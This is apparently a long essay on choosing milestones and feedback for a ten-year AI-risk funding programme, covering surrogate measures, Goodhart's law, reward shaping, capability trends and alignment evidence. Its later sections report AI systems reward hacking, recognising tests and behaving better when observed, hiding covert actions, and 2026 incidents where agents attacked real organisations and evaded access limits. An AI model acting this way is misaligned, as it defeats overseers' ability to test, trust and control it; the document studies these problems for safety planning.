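With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simple method gave almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded over time. With one quarter of data, though, the simple method was closer than the index. Athey and colleagues could tell that one quarter was too few and six were enough because they had the nine-year results for comparison. They suggest building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, which future researchers could use without waiting.

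The index did well even though one of its assumptions seems to have been false. People with the same record in the first six quarters later had slightly different employment rates in Riverside than at the other sites, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Athey and colleagues also calculated how large or small the true effect could be without the stronger assumptions. Without the assumption that the six quarters capture the whole effect, it could be anywhere from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without the assumption that the sites are comparable, the range is from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. So even with thousands of people and a randomised trial, the early data alone could not establish that the programme helped.

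The AI-risk programme lacks the older records. The foundation could run an experiment that gives some developers its tests early and others late, and measure how their behaviour differs. But nobody has records of other civilisations that behaved in these ways and then went through the transition.

### When the link is known

Sometimes people understand the link between a milestone and an outcome so well that they don't need such records. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They wanted to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists don't expect the layer to recover fully until the middle of this century or later, but falling CFC production was a trustworthy sign of progress from the start.

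Chemists could judge the milestone's worth without waiting to see whether the treaty succeeded, because they knew what would happen to the gases at each step. Strong sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks CFCs apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Researchers had measured such reactions in laboratories, and in 1987 they flew instruments through the air near Antarctica and found that ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high.

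Scientists could also check several stages between the treaty and its goal by comparing the production that countries reported with the amount of CFCs in the air, and both with the state of the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years. They could not have found this from official production figures alone, because countries were reporting almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

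After the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, many manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. Falling CFC production was a good surrogate for the treaty's effect on the ozone layer because the chemistry was well understood, but it was a poor surrogate for the treaty's overall effect on the planet because it left out the warming caused by the replacements.

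Some milestones in an AI plan may come close to standing in for the final outcome. If developers keep a system's controls on a computer that the system cannot reach, engineers can say with some confidence which kinds of interference this prevents. But no established science connects today's test results to the behavior of much more capable systems when people depend on them.

### Goodhart's law

The link between a milestone and its goal is less stable when it depends on people's choices than when it depends on something like ozone chemistry, which stays the same however hard governments try to meet their targets. In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns tended to break down when the authorities tried to use them to control the economy. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to measures of every kind.

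The milestone formula shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, the foundation raised the chance of adoption from 20% to 50%, and adoption was worth 2 points. Suppose the directors reward staff for each developer they sign up. The staff make the tests quicker and drop the parts developers find most awkward. The chance of adoption rises to 80%, but adoption is worth only 0.2 points. The increase in the chance of adoption doubles from 30 to 60 percentage points, but the gain falls from 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points, to 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12 points.

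A measure can also mislead even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. Suppose the foundation scores research proposals, and differences in score reflect usefulness and luck in equal parts. On average, a proposal that scores 20 points above the mean will be only 10 points more useful than the mean. The harder the foundation selects for high scores, the more luck it selects along with usefulness. Selecting by score is still better than choosing at random, but the winning proposals will usually do less good than the foundation would expect from their scores.

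### Giving credit to the steps along the way

An agent might try to work out how much every step toward a goal is worth, instead of choosing one milestone. This is part of the problem of credit assignment, which means identifying which earlier actions caused a later result. In a simple maze, an agent can learn these values over repeated runs. Suppose it walks from room A to room B to room C, and then reaches an exit with a prize. On the first run it learns that C is valuable because it leads to the exit. On the second it learns that B is valuable because it leads to C. By the end of the third it knows that A is valuable too, so from then on it gets useful feedback as soon as it enters the maze.

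In 2004, Denrell, Fang and Levinthal modelled how people in organisations repeat a complicated task and gradually learn the value of steps that bring no immediate reward. Even partial knowledge of these values was very useful in the model, although staff turnover could easily destroy it. But people gain this knowledge by completing the task and starting again, and nobody can repeat the transition to a post-singularity future. A foundation planning for that transition has to estimate the value of its milestones from theory, or from cases that seem similar, such as the history of aviation safety.

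Developers of AI systems have the same trouble when they want a chatbot to improve users' lives over months or years. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these benefits are delayed and hard to observe, so developers train on plentiful signals, such as whether users like a reply. The chatbots then become very good at pleasing people. Salamon says CFAR's staff drifted towards quick signals for much the same reason.

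### Rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems through rewards. A system rewarded only at the end may take far too long to learn, so researchers often add small rewards along the way. These extra rewards can backfire. In a well-known case from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

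In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising that state is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the system gains the increase in potential as reward when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount when it returns.

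To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards along a path from state s₀ to a final state s_T, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the added rewards are summed along a path, the potentials of the states between the start and the end cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) on every path. Every way of behaving therefore gains or loses the same amount, so whichever was best before is still best. This holds even if the designer's guesses are wrong, although bad guesses can slow the system's learning.

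The formula suggests some rules for paying people to reach milestones. Suppose the foundation pays a team $40,000 when it has a working test and another $60,000 when a developer adopts it. If the developer later drops the test, the team should lose the $60,000, or at least have to win the developer back before it earns any more adoption money. Otherwise the team could earn the most by signing up the same developer repeatedly. The foundation should also pay for states of the world, such as a test in regular use, rather than for activities such as meetings, which a team can repeat without making progress.

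But the proof works because there is still a real reward at the end. Setting the final potential to zero makes the milestone payments an advance, which the team repays when the true result arrives. If no true reward ever comes, each team's total is −Φ(s₀), whether its plan was brilliant or useless. Milestone payments of this kind can help people reach a real reward, but they cannot replace it. If the foundation lets teams keep the money instead, the teams have a reason to reach the milestones, but the usefulness of the payments then depends on whether the foundation chose the milestones well.

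### The dispute over a charity evaluator

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends charities based on evidence of how much good a donation does. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked, *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, meaning projects based on the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. People replied with several practical reasons, including that a few large funders provide most of the money and that the field changes so fast that reviews would soon be out of date.

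One commenter thought the more obvious reason was that longtermist work has "no concrete feedback loops". They argued that it was essentially impossible to judge objectively how much a charity had lowered existential risk, and that the best an evaluator could do was look at people's track records and the quality of their reasoning.

Jeff, who works in biosecurity, replied that this was much too strong. Nobody can use the prevention of human extinction as a feedback loop, but projects have earlier steps. His team wants to identify future pandemics sooner by reading the genetic material in samples, and he listed questions it could answer now:

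- If a certain share of people have a virus, how much of it should appear in the data?
- How well can the team identify known pathogens?
- Can it find new ones? If it ignores what it knows about a familiar pathogen, can it still detect it?
- Which ways of preparing samples give the most material from human viruses?

The team can test whether it would notice a new pandemic by ignoring what is already known about a familiar pathogen. This is a clever way to get feedback about a rare event, because the team can repeat the test as often as it likes instead of waiting for new pandemics.

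The first commenter admitted that their claim had probably been too strong and that biosecurity might be unusually clear compared with AI work. But they still thought Jeff's questions were several proxies removed from existential risk. To connect the two, an evaluator would also have to know how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, how often a slightly better method would catch a threat that others would miss, how much early detection reduces the danger, and how large the danger is to begin with.

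Jeff was right that feedback exists, and his team can use it to choose a laboratory method. But a donor cannot use it to choose between funding pandemic detection and AI safety, as the commenter correctly pointed out. Suppose the team's work raises the chance of early detection by 30 percentage points. If early detection would prevent a tenth of a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe, the work lowers the total risk by 0.003 percentage points. If it would prevent a hundredth of a 0.01% risk, the work lowers the total risk by 0.00003 points. Even if the team measured the 30-point increase very precisely, estimates of the benefit could still differ by a factor of 100.

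People who evaluate charities that lack feedback may also get little feedback on their own work. Larks, another participant, had reviewed AI safety charities for many years. The reviews became a huge amount of rather painful work, and Larks was never sure how many people they helped. Some donors did say the reviews had helped them, sometimes years later.

### Counting in microdooms

A commenter who wanted such an evaluator tried to show that rough numbers are better than none. They measured benefits in microdooms, or one-in-a-million reductions in the probability of doom. Their first example was a campaign for a law regulating the training of the most advanced AI systems. They gave the law a 4% chance of passing and guessed that, if passed, it would cut the risk by 1 percentage point. The campaign therefore had an expected benefit of 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms.

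Their other example was a year of research by an average participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They put all alignment research so far at 3,000 person-years, three times their initial estimate. They guessed that this work had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that a full solution was half of what humanity needs to avoid catastrophe. An average year of work was therefore worth 0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000, or about 1.7 microdooms. The two results don't show that campaigns are better value, because one covers a whole campaign and the other covers one person's year.

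The commenter called both estimates terrible but thought ten hours of work on each could greatly narrow the uncertainty. That depends on which inputs anyone can check.

| Input | Value | What could check it before the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 4% | The record of similar bills, and eventually a vote |
| Effect of the law on the risk | 1 point | Nothing directly |
| Alignment research so far | 3,000 person-years | A count |
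| A participant's work compared with the average | Equal | Partly, how much other researchers use it |
| Share of the alignment problem solved | 1% | Nothing, unless people agree on what a full solution is |
| Share of what humanity needs that a solution would provide | 50% | Nothing directly |

A careful count might show that 1,000 person-years was the right figure after all, which would raise the value of a year's research to 5 microdooms. But if the share of the problem solved could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the value at 3,000 person-years ranges from about 0.17 to 17 microdooms. Ten hours of counting would hardly narrow that range. The calculation also assumes that one more researcher achieves as much as the average past researcher, which would be wrong if the easiest discoveries came first.

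It is uncertain whether the law would lower the risk or raise it. The commenter noted that it might get in the way of better efforts, or create a regulator that industry soon captures, and so could add 5 points of risk. The campaign would then be worth minus 2,000 microdooms. Suppose the chance of this bad result is q, and otherwise the law cuts the risk by 1 point as hoped. The expected cut in risk if the law passes is (1 − q) × 1 − q × 5, or 1 − 6q points, which is zero when q is one in six. Someone who thinks the law has a 10% chance of backfiring should therefore support the campaign, and someone who thinks it has a 25% chance should oppose it. They could not settle this disagreement by seeing whether the law passed.

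The commenter who had doubted the feedback loops agreed that such numbers help people clarify their own views, but feared that a final figure would mislead less informed donors. The commenter suggested that charities publish their own estimates, so that readers could see what each charity assumed and what it would count as success. This seems the best use of microdooms, because although the totals deserve little trust, a written calculation makes it easy to find the guess that everything else depends on.

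### Choosing milestones for the ten-year programme

The directors of the AI-risk programme could choose milestones in the following way.

1. **Write out the whole chain, from training researchers to averting a catastrophe.** The directors should record a guess for each link, including how likely it is to do harm.

2. **Measure as far along the chain as early results allow.** A published test says little about whether developers are more careful. A release that a developer delayed because of a test says much more. But a milestone that arrives in 2035 is too late for most of the grants, and the fastest forecasts of the transition make results from the first year especially valuable.

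3. **Find ways to rehearse the rare event.** Researchers could train ten AI systems to hide a harmful habit, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask a separate team to find them using the foundation's tests. This is the AI counterpart of pretending not to know a familiar virus.

4. **Look for a comparison group.** The foundation could follow applicants who narrowly missed a place on its courses as well as those who narrowly won one. If both groups end up doing the same work, the courses probably made little difference to the people at the margin.

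5. **Ask how the milestone could happen while the risk stayed the same or rose.** If the staff can easily think of a way, they should change the milestone or add a second measurement that would reveal the problem, as air samples did for CFCs. People whose pay does not depend on the answer should do the measuring.

6. **Decide in advance which results would show that the plan is failing.** The directors should write down a date for each result, and what they would do about it.

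The programme might then have a list like this one.

| Milestone | Date | Result that would count against the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The tests find hidden habits in AI systems | End of 2027 | They find five or fewer out of ten, or raise as many alarms about ordinary systems |
| Graduates do safety research | End of 2029 | They do no more of it than applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| Developers run the tests before releasing a system | End of 2029 | Systems have failed the tests, and no developer has changed or delayed a release |
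| Regulators require such tests | End of 2031 | The rules let developers choose tests that they know their systems will pass |

The directors can learn a lot from a result like the one in the first row. Suppose a good set of tests finds each hidden habit 80% of the time and a poor set 40% of the time. The chance of finding five or fewer out of ten is about 3% with the good set and about 83% with the poor set. If the directors were 50% confident that their tests were good, their confidence should fall to about 4% if the tests find five or fewer, and rise to about 85% if they find six or more.

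The directors would learn this within a year, early enough to redirect most of the money. They would still have to judge whether a habit that researchers planted is as hard to find as one that a far more capable system had reason to hide.

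## What do present AI systems tell us about how the transition will go?

The directors of the ten-year programme cannot see how a future AI system will behave when it has a real chance to seize power, but they can study the systems that exist now. These systems provide separate evidence on how soon the transition will come and on whether it will go well. The directors get new numbers on timing almost every month. Their evidence on whether it will go well comes mostly from weaker systems in situations that researchers have set up, and in 2026 such tests missed several serious problems.

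### Time horizons

The non-profit METR publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt self-contained tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

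In a simple version of the curve, if t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

An agent with a horizon of four hours and a k of 1 should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new contractor could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. An agent's success rate at its horizon is 50% overall, but it varies between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another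 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about twenty months.

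### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Some benchmarks are harder than others, and few models have taken all of them, so Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In outline,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

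GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 on this index, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The top score has risen by about 16 points a year since GPT-5, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. Public models are therefore improving fast, but with little sign of acceleration. The index's units have no everyday meaning, and nobody knows what score an AI would have when it could replace a laboratory's researchers.

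### Exhausted tests and disputed passes

Both measures stop working when models pass nearly everything. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.2, models with abilities of 150, 160 and 170 should score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The step from 160 to 170 raises the score by less than two percentage points, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable horizons above sixteen hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long these would take people. The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 137 minutes, then at 214 minutes after revising its tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026).

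Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such cases with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to rescore them. Their decisions can change the horizon considerably. An agent that passes half of all sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon of sixteen hours. If reviewers decide that a fifth of those passes were cheating, the pass rate falls to 40%, and the horizon falls to less than eleven hours if k stays at 1.

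Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. The November update included some that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The poor results on evaluation design matter to the foundation, since half of its money pays people to do that work.

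### What laboratories report about their own research

Employees of AI companies are best placed to see whether AI is speeding up AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently.

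Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures discredit the famous extrapolations. Agents that can do a week's work in METR's tests complete less than half of the half-day tasks at OpenAI, where the work is messier. Naam is right about the gap, but it is less clear whether the gap means slower growth. If the simple curve above applies with a k of 1, OpenAI's figures imply that its internal 50% horizon doubled every four or five months between March and October, which is close to METR's trend. Naam instead looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds much slower growth between June and October.

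Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine its data. After eleven weeks there, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But the estimate depends heavily on the method, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show.

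| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls about their own productivity | Up to 12 times | Staff gave quick answers, and one person's speed is not the company's |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | It covers easily checked tasks and includes unreleased models |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Analysts could defend several choices |
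| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | Companies may tune their models to benchmarks to different degrees |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the total speed-up was 1.9 times, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, the number that surprised Lifland and colleagues. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had not expected much acceleration either.

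Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics worried that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, though they quoted no figures of their own.

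Even with a reliable figure, we would not know what happens next. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. More research labour has already sped up progress, which is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any speed-up, though the shortage could still limit progress later.

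The measures differ by a factor of two or more, but all show rapid progress, which counts against a ten-year plan.

### Karnofsky's two positions

In July 2025 Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI safety work had changed completely. Around 2016, people in the field mostly theorised or tried to convince others of the danger, and could seldom tell whether they were making progress. At Open Philanthropy, he said, praise for a colleague's work was just an opinion. By 2025 a researcher could choose a technical problem, try a solution and find out whether it worked.

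Reward hacking was one of his examples. If a model cheats on programming tasks, researchers can change its training and count how often it cheats afterwards. It apparently helped to tell the model during training that cheating was fine, and to tell it in real use that it was not. Training then rewards the model for doing something it has permission to do, so it is less likely to teach the model to break rules.

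Karnofsky had recently joined Anthropic, which does a lot of this research, and his family's large stake in the company is a reason to treat his enthusiasm with care. He had been much less hopeful in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay he wrote before he joined. It gave four reasons why an AI system that passes its tests might still be dangerous, and these have held up differently since then.

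| Karnofsky's name for the problem | Why a good test result might mislead | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping for years | The AI may have learned to conceal bad behaviour | Partly eased: researchers can plant bad behaviour and see which methods find it |
| King Lear, who misjudged his daughters before giving up his throne | The AI may behave well only while people have power over it | Little changed: nobody can safely run the real test |
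| Lab mice | Present AI may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters | Much eased: present systems cheat and break rules without special training |
| First contact with extraterrestrials | Methods that work on human-like AI may fail on far more capable AI | Unchanged |

Karnofsky had expected the lab-mice problem to be temporary, and he probably changed his mind largely because it eased. His two positions are compatible. Researchers now get feedback that is timely, frequent and easy to trace to what they did, but it may still not be relevant, because the foundation cares about how AI will behave once people can no longer correct it. Karnofsky conceded in 2025 that a model that seemed to cheat less might only be hiding it better. He thought present models were unreliable enough for researchers to put some limits on this possibility.

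### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, believes the remaining gap is fatal. In 2022 he argued that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run an AI system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He thought people could solve alignment with unlimited attempts, because they could learn from their failures as other engineers do. But they can only practise on systems too weak to kill everyone, and he expected methods that worked on those systems to fail on more capable ones.

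This argument is most convincing if AI goes quickly from harmless to overwhelming. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky described a slower route, in which AI systems of roughly human ability might misbehave in various ways without all seeking power, and developers could get useful work from them with fairly simple precautions. A few months of such work could amount to millions of person-years, much of it spent on making the next systems safe. Developers would then have many chances to learn before anything irreversible happened.

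Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that someone must still judge whether the safety research is sound, and that a mistake may not show until the critical try. So it matters a lot whether AI can do trustworthy safety research, and whether researchers can produce failures in weak systems that resemble the ones they fear in strong systems.

### Models trained to misbehave, and models that recognise tests

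In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built what researchers call a model organism, an AI system deliberately given a bad trait so that it can be studied. They trained it to give whatever answers automated graders would rate highly, including answers that exploited the graders' mistakes. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

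This kind of experiment addresses the Lance Armstrong problem directly, because the researchers know the right answer and can score the investigators. But it shares a weakness with the planted-habit milestone in the foundation's plan, because a trait that researchers add with brief training may be easier to find than one that develops over a long training run.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

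OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained a model called o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model behaved better if it believed it was in a test than if it did not.

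Recognising tests could greatly lower a model's measured rate of covert action. A model that acts covertly in 10% of situations it takes to be real, and never in situations it takes to be tests, would act covertly in only 0.4% of tests if it recognised 96% of them. Its behaviour in real use would not have improved. Nobody has shown that this explains most of the fall in o3's rate, and the training probably had some real effect. But better test results alone cannot show whether a model has become more honest or just better at recognising tests.

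### Automated alignment researchers

If AI could do alignment research, the field might keep up with faster AI progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small models.

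For each kind of bad behaviour, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others proposed training methods, and each wrote a short paper about its method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agents trained the target model for about half an hour per attempt and received a score from a separate program.
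5. They shared what they had learned and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which rewards progress on all of them. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 36% on another would get 48%, while one that closed the whole gap on the first and none on the second would get zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

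The agents improved the scores for all ten kinds of bad behaviour. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour gave similar results in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

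The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not see their results and try again. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150, while there were only about four human ideas per behaviour. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The unseen benchmark and the conversations guard against this error, so the improvement is real even if the lead over people is uncertain.

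For the foundation, the larger limitation is the choice of problem. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that benchmarks could already measure, and left out tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as uncovering information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. Their agents therefore had the quick, reliable feedback that alignment research lacks on its most important problems. If an automated researcher produced a subtly wrong argument that a superhuman system would be safe, no benchmark could detect the error. The study makes Karnofsky's hope of cheap, abundant safety research more plausible, but does not answer Yudkowsky's objection.

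### The incidents of 2026

Developers also learned from unplanned failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a real AI platform. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

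According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, and OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Karnofsky warned a year earlier that AI could have its own Chernobyl without anyone noticing, partly because companies have good reasons to protect their customers' privacy. The victim did notice this attack, but the developer took a week to recognise its part in it.

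At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This is direct evidence about the quality of such checks, and it is more informative than another clean result would have been.

The companies responded quickly. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month the Wall Street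 Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

OpenAI also says that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September, growing significantly faster after the July attack. So developers acted on the feedback from the incidents, but it is less clear whether they fixed the underlying problem.

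### Corrections and patches

In his 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots", meaning cases in which weaker systems seek power in harmful ways while people can still stop them. He expects them to make developers and governments more careful, and considers this corrective feedback a real source of hope. But he does not think it guarantees success, because people can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and competition can tempt some of them to go ahead anyway.

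A developer can respond to a warning shot by correcting its cause or by patching only the case that was discovered. Either way, the original behaviour will disappear from later tests. For example, Anthropic has added a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules to its pre-release checks. If a later model declines to break the rules in that exercise, it may respect limits in general, or it may only have learned how to behave in exercises of this type.

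Testing a fix in new situations can help show whether it is a general correction or a narrow patch. Imagine that a developer thinks the two are equally likely and tries the fix in five unrelated situations. The model would pass each test 95% of the time with a general correction, and half of the time with a patch. If it passes all five, the developer's confidence that the correction is general should rise from 50% to 96%, whereas passing the original test again would hardly change that confidence.

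Chen and colleagues similarly found that their agents' improvement carried over to other tests when they optimised for several different benchmarks, but not when they optimised for only one. Developers who want to correct a failure should therefore reproduce it in many forms and keep some of those forms out of training.

A company that does not know why a fault arose will also find it hard to be sure that the fault is gone. Anthropic found that its models had reasoned in a biased way, but could not identify a single root cause. It observed less of this bias in later models, which is a promising sign, and suggested that newer training environments were responsible.

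OpenAI's second incident came only weeks after its first pause. This suggests that the early measures were incomplete. It may also mean that OpenAI had become better at catching problems, which would make incidents look more common even as the danger fell. Observers cannot tell which is true from the number of incidents unless they also know how closely each company was monitoring its systems.

Correcting one company's models would leave other companies' models uncorrected. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Karnofsky thinks that a large change in political will is most likely to come from new evidence or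 a visible incident. July's attack was a visible incident, but it did not produce agreement on slowing down.

Even when a company defines a warning sign in advance, people can disagree about whether it has appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

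An AI system that behaved well until it could misbehave successfully would cause no earlier incidents to warn people. A fall in incidents would therefore be reassuring only if people had some other way to examine the system's goals.

### Short feedback loops and long-term goals

AI developers can train a model by trial and error to pass a programming test, because they see the result within minutes, but they cannot train it this way to improve the next century. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo disagreed online about how much this matters.

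Christiano argued that training by trial and error favours goals that are easy to measure. He concluded that as AI took over more of the decisions that shape the future, it would steer towards measurable results, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and human reasoning about what people really want would lose influence. He thought this was already happening among organisations, where those with clear measures find it easier to stay focused and so tend to outcompete those without them.

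Ngo doubted both steps. He replied that chasing measures helps an organisation succeed only if its success depends on people who watch those measures. A company that pursues revenue growth at any cost is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues growth it can sustain. He also argued that developers would not need to train AI on century-long tasks, because they could teach it to reason well on tasks with quick results and it could then apply that skill to slower ones. People do this when they enter a new field and soon learn to pursue sophisticated goals that someone has explained.

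Christiano agreed that skills might carry over from short tasks to long ones, and thought a system trained on 100-day plans might well be able to plan for 10,000 days. But he did not think this showed that its goals would carry over in the way people hoped. A system trained on measurable short-term results might pursue similar measurable results over a longer period.

The foundation could run into this if it used AI to choose its grants. It might train a system on past grants, scoring each choice by how many developers had adopted a safety test within a year. The system could learn to lower the risk of catastrophe by increasing adoption, or it could learn to maximise adoption for its own sake. If both aims favoured the same grants in every training case, the foundation could not tell from the scores which one the system had learned. Over ten years, a system that maximised adoption could come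 to promote tests that everyone adopts because they never delay a release.

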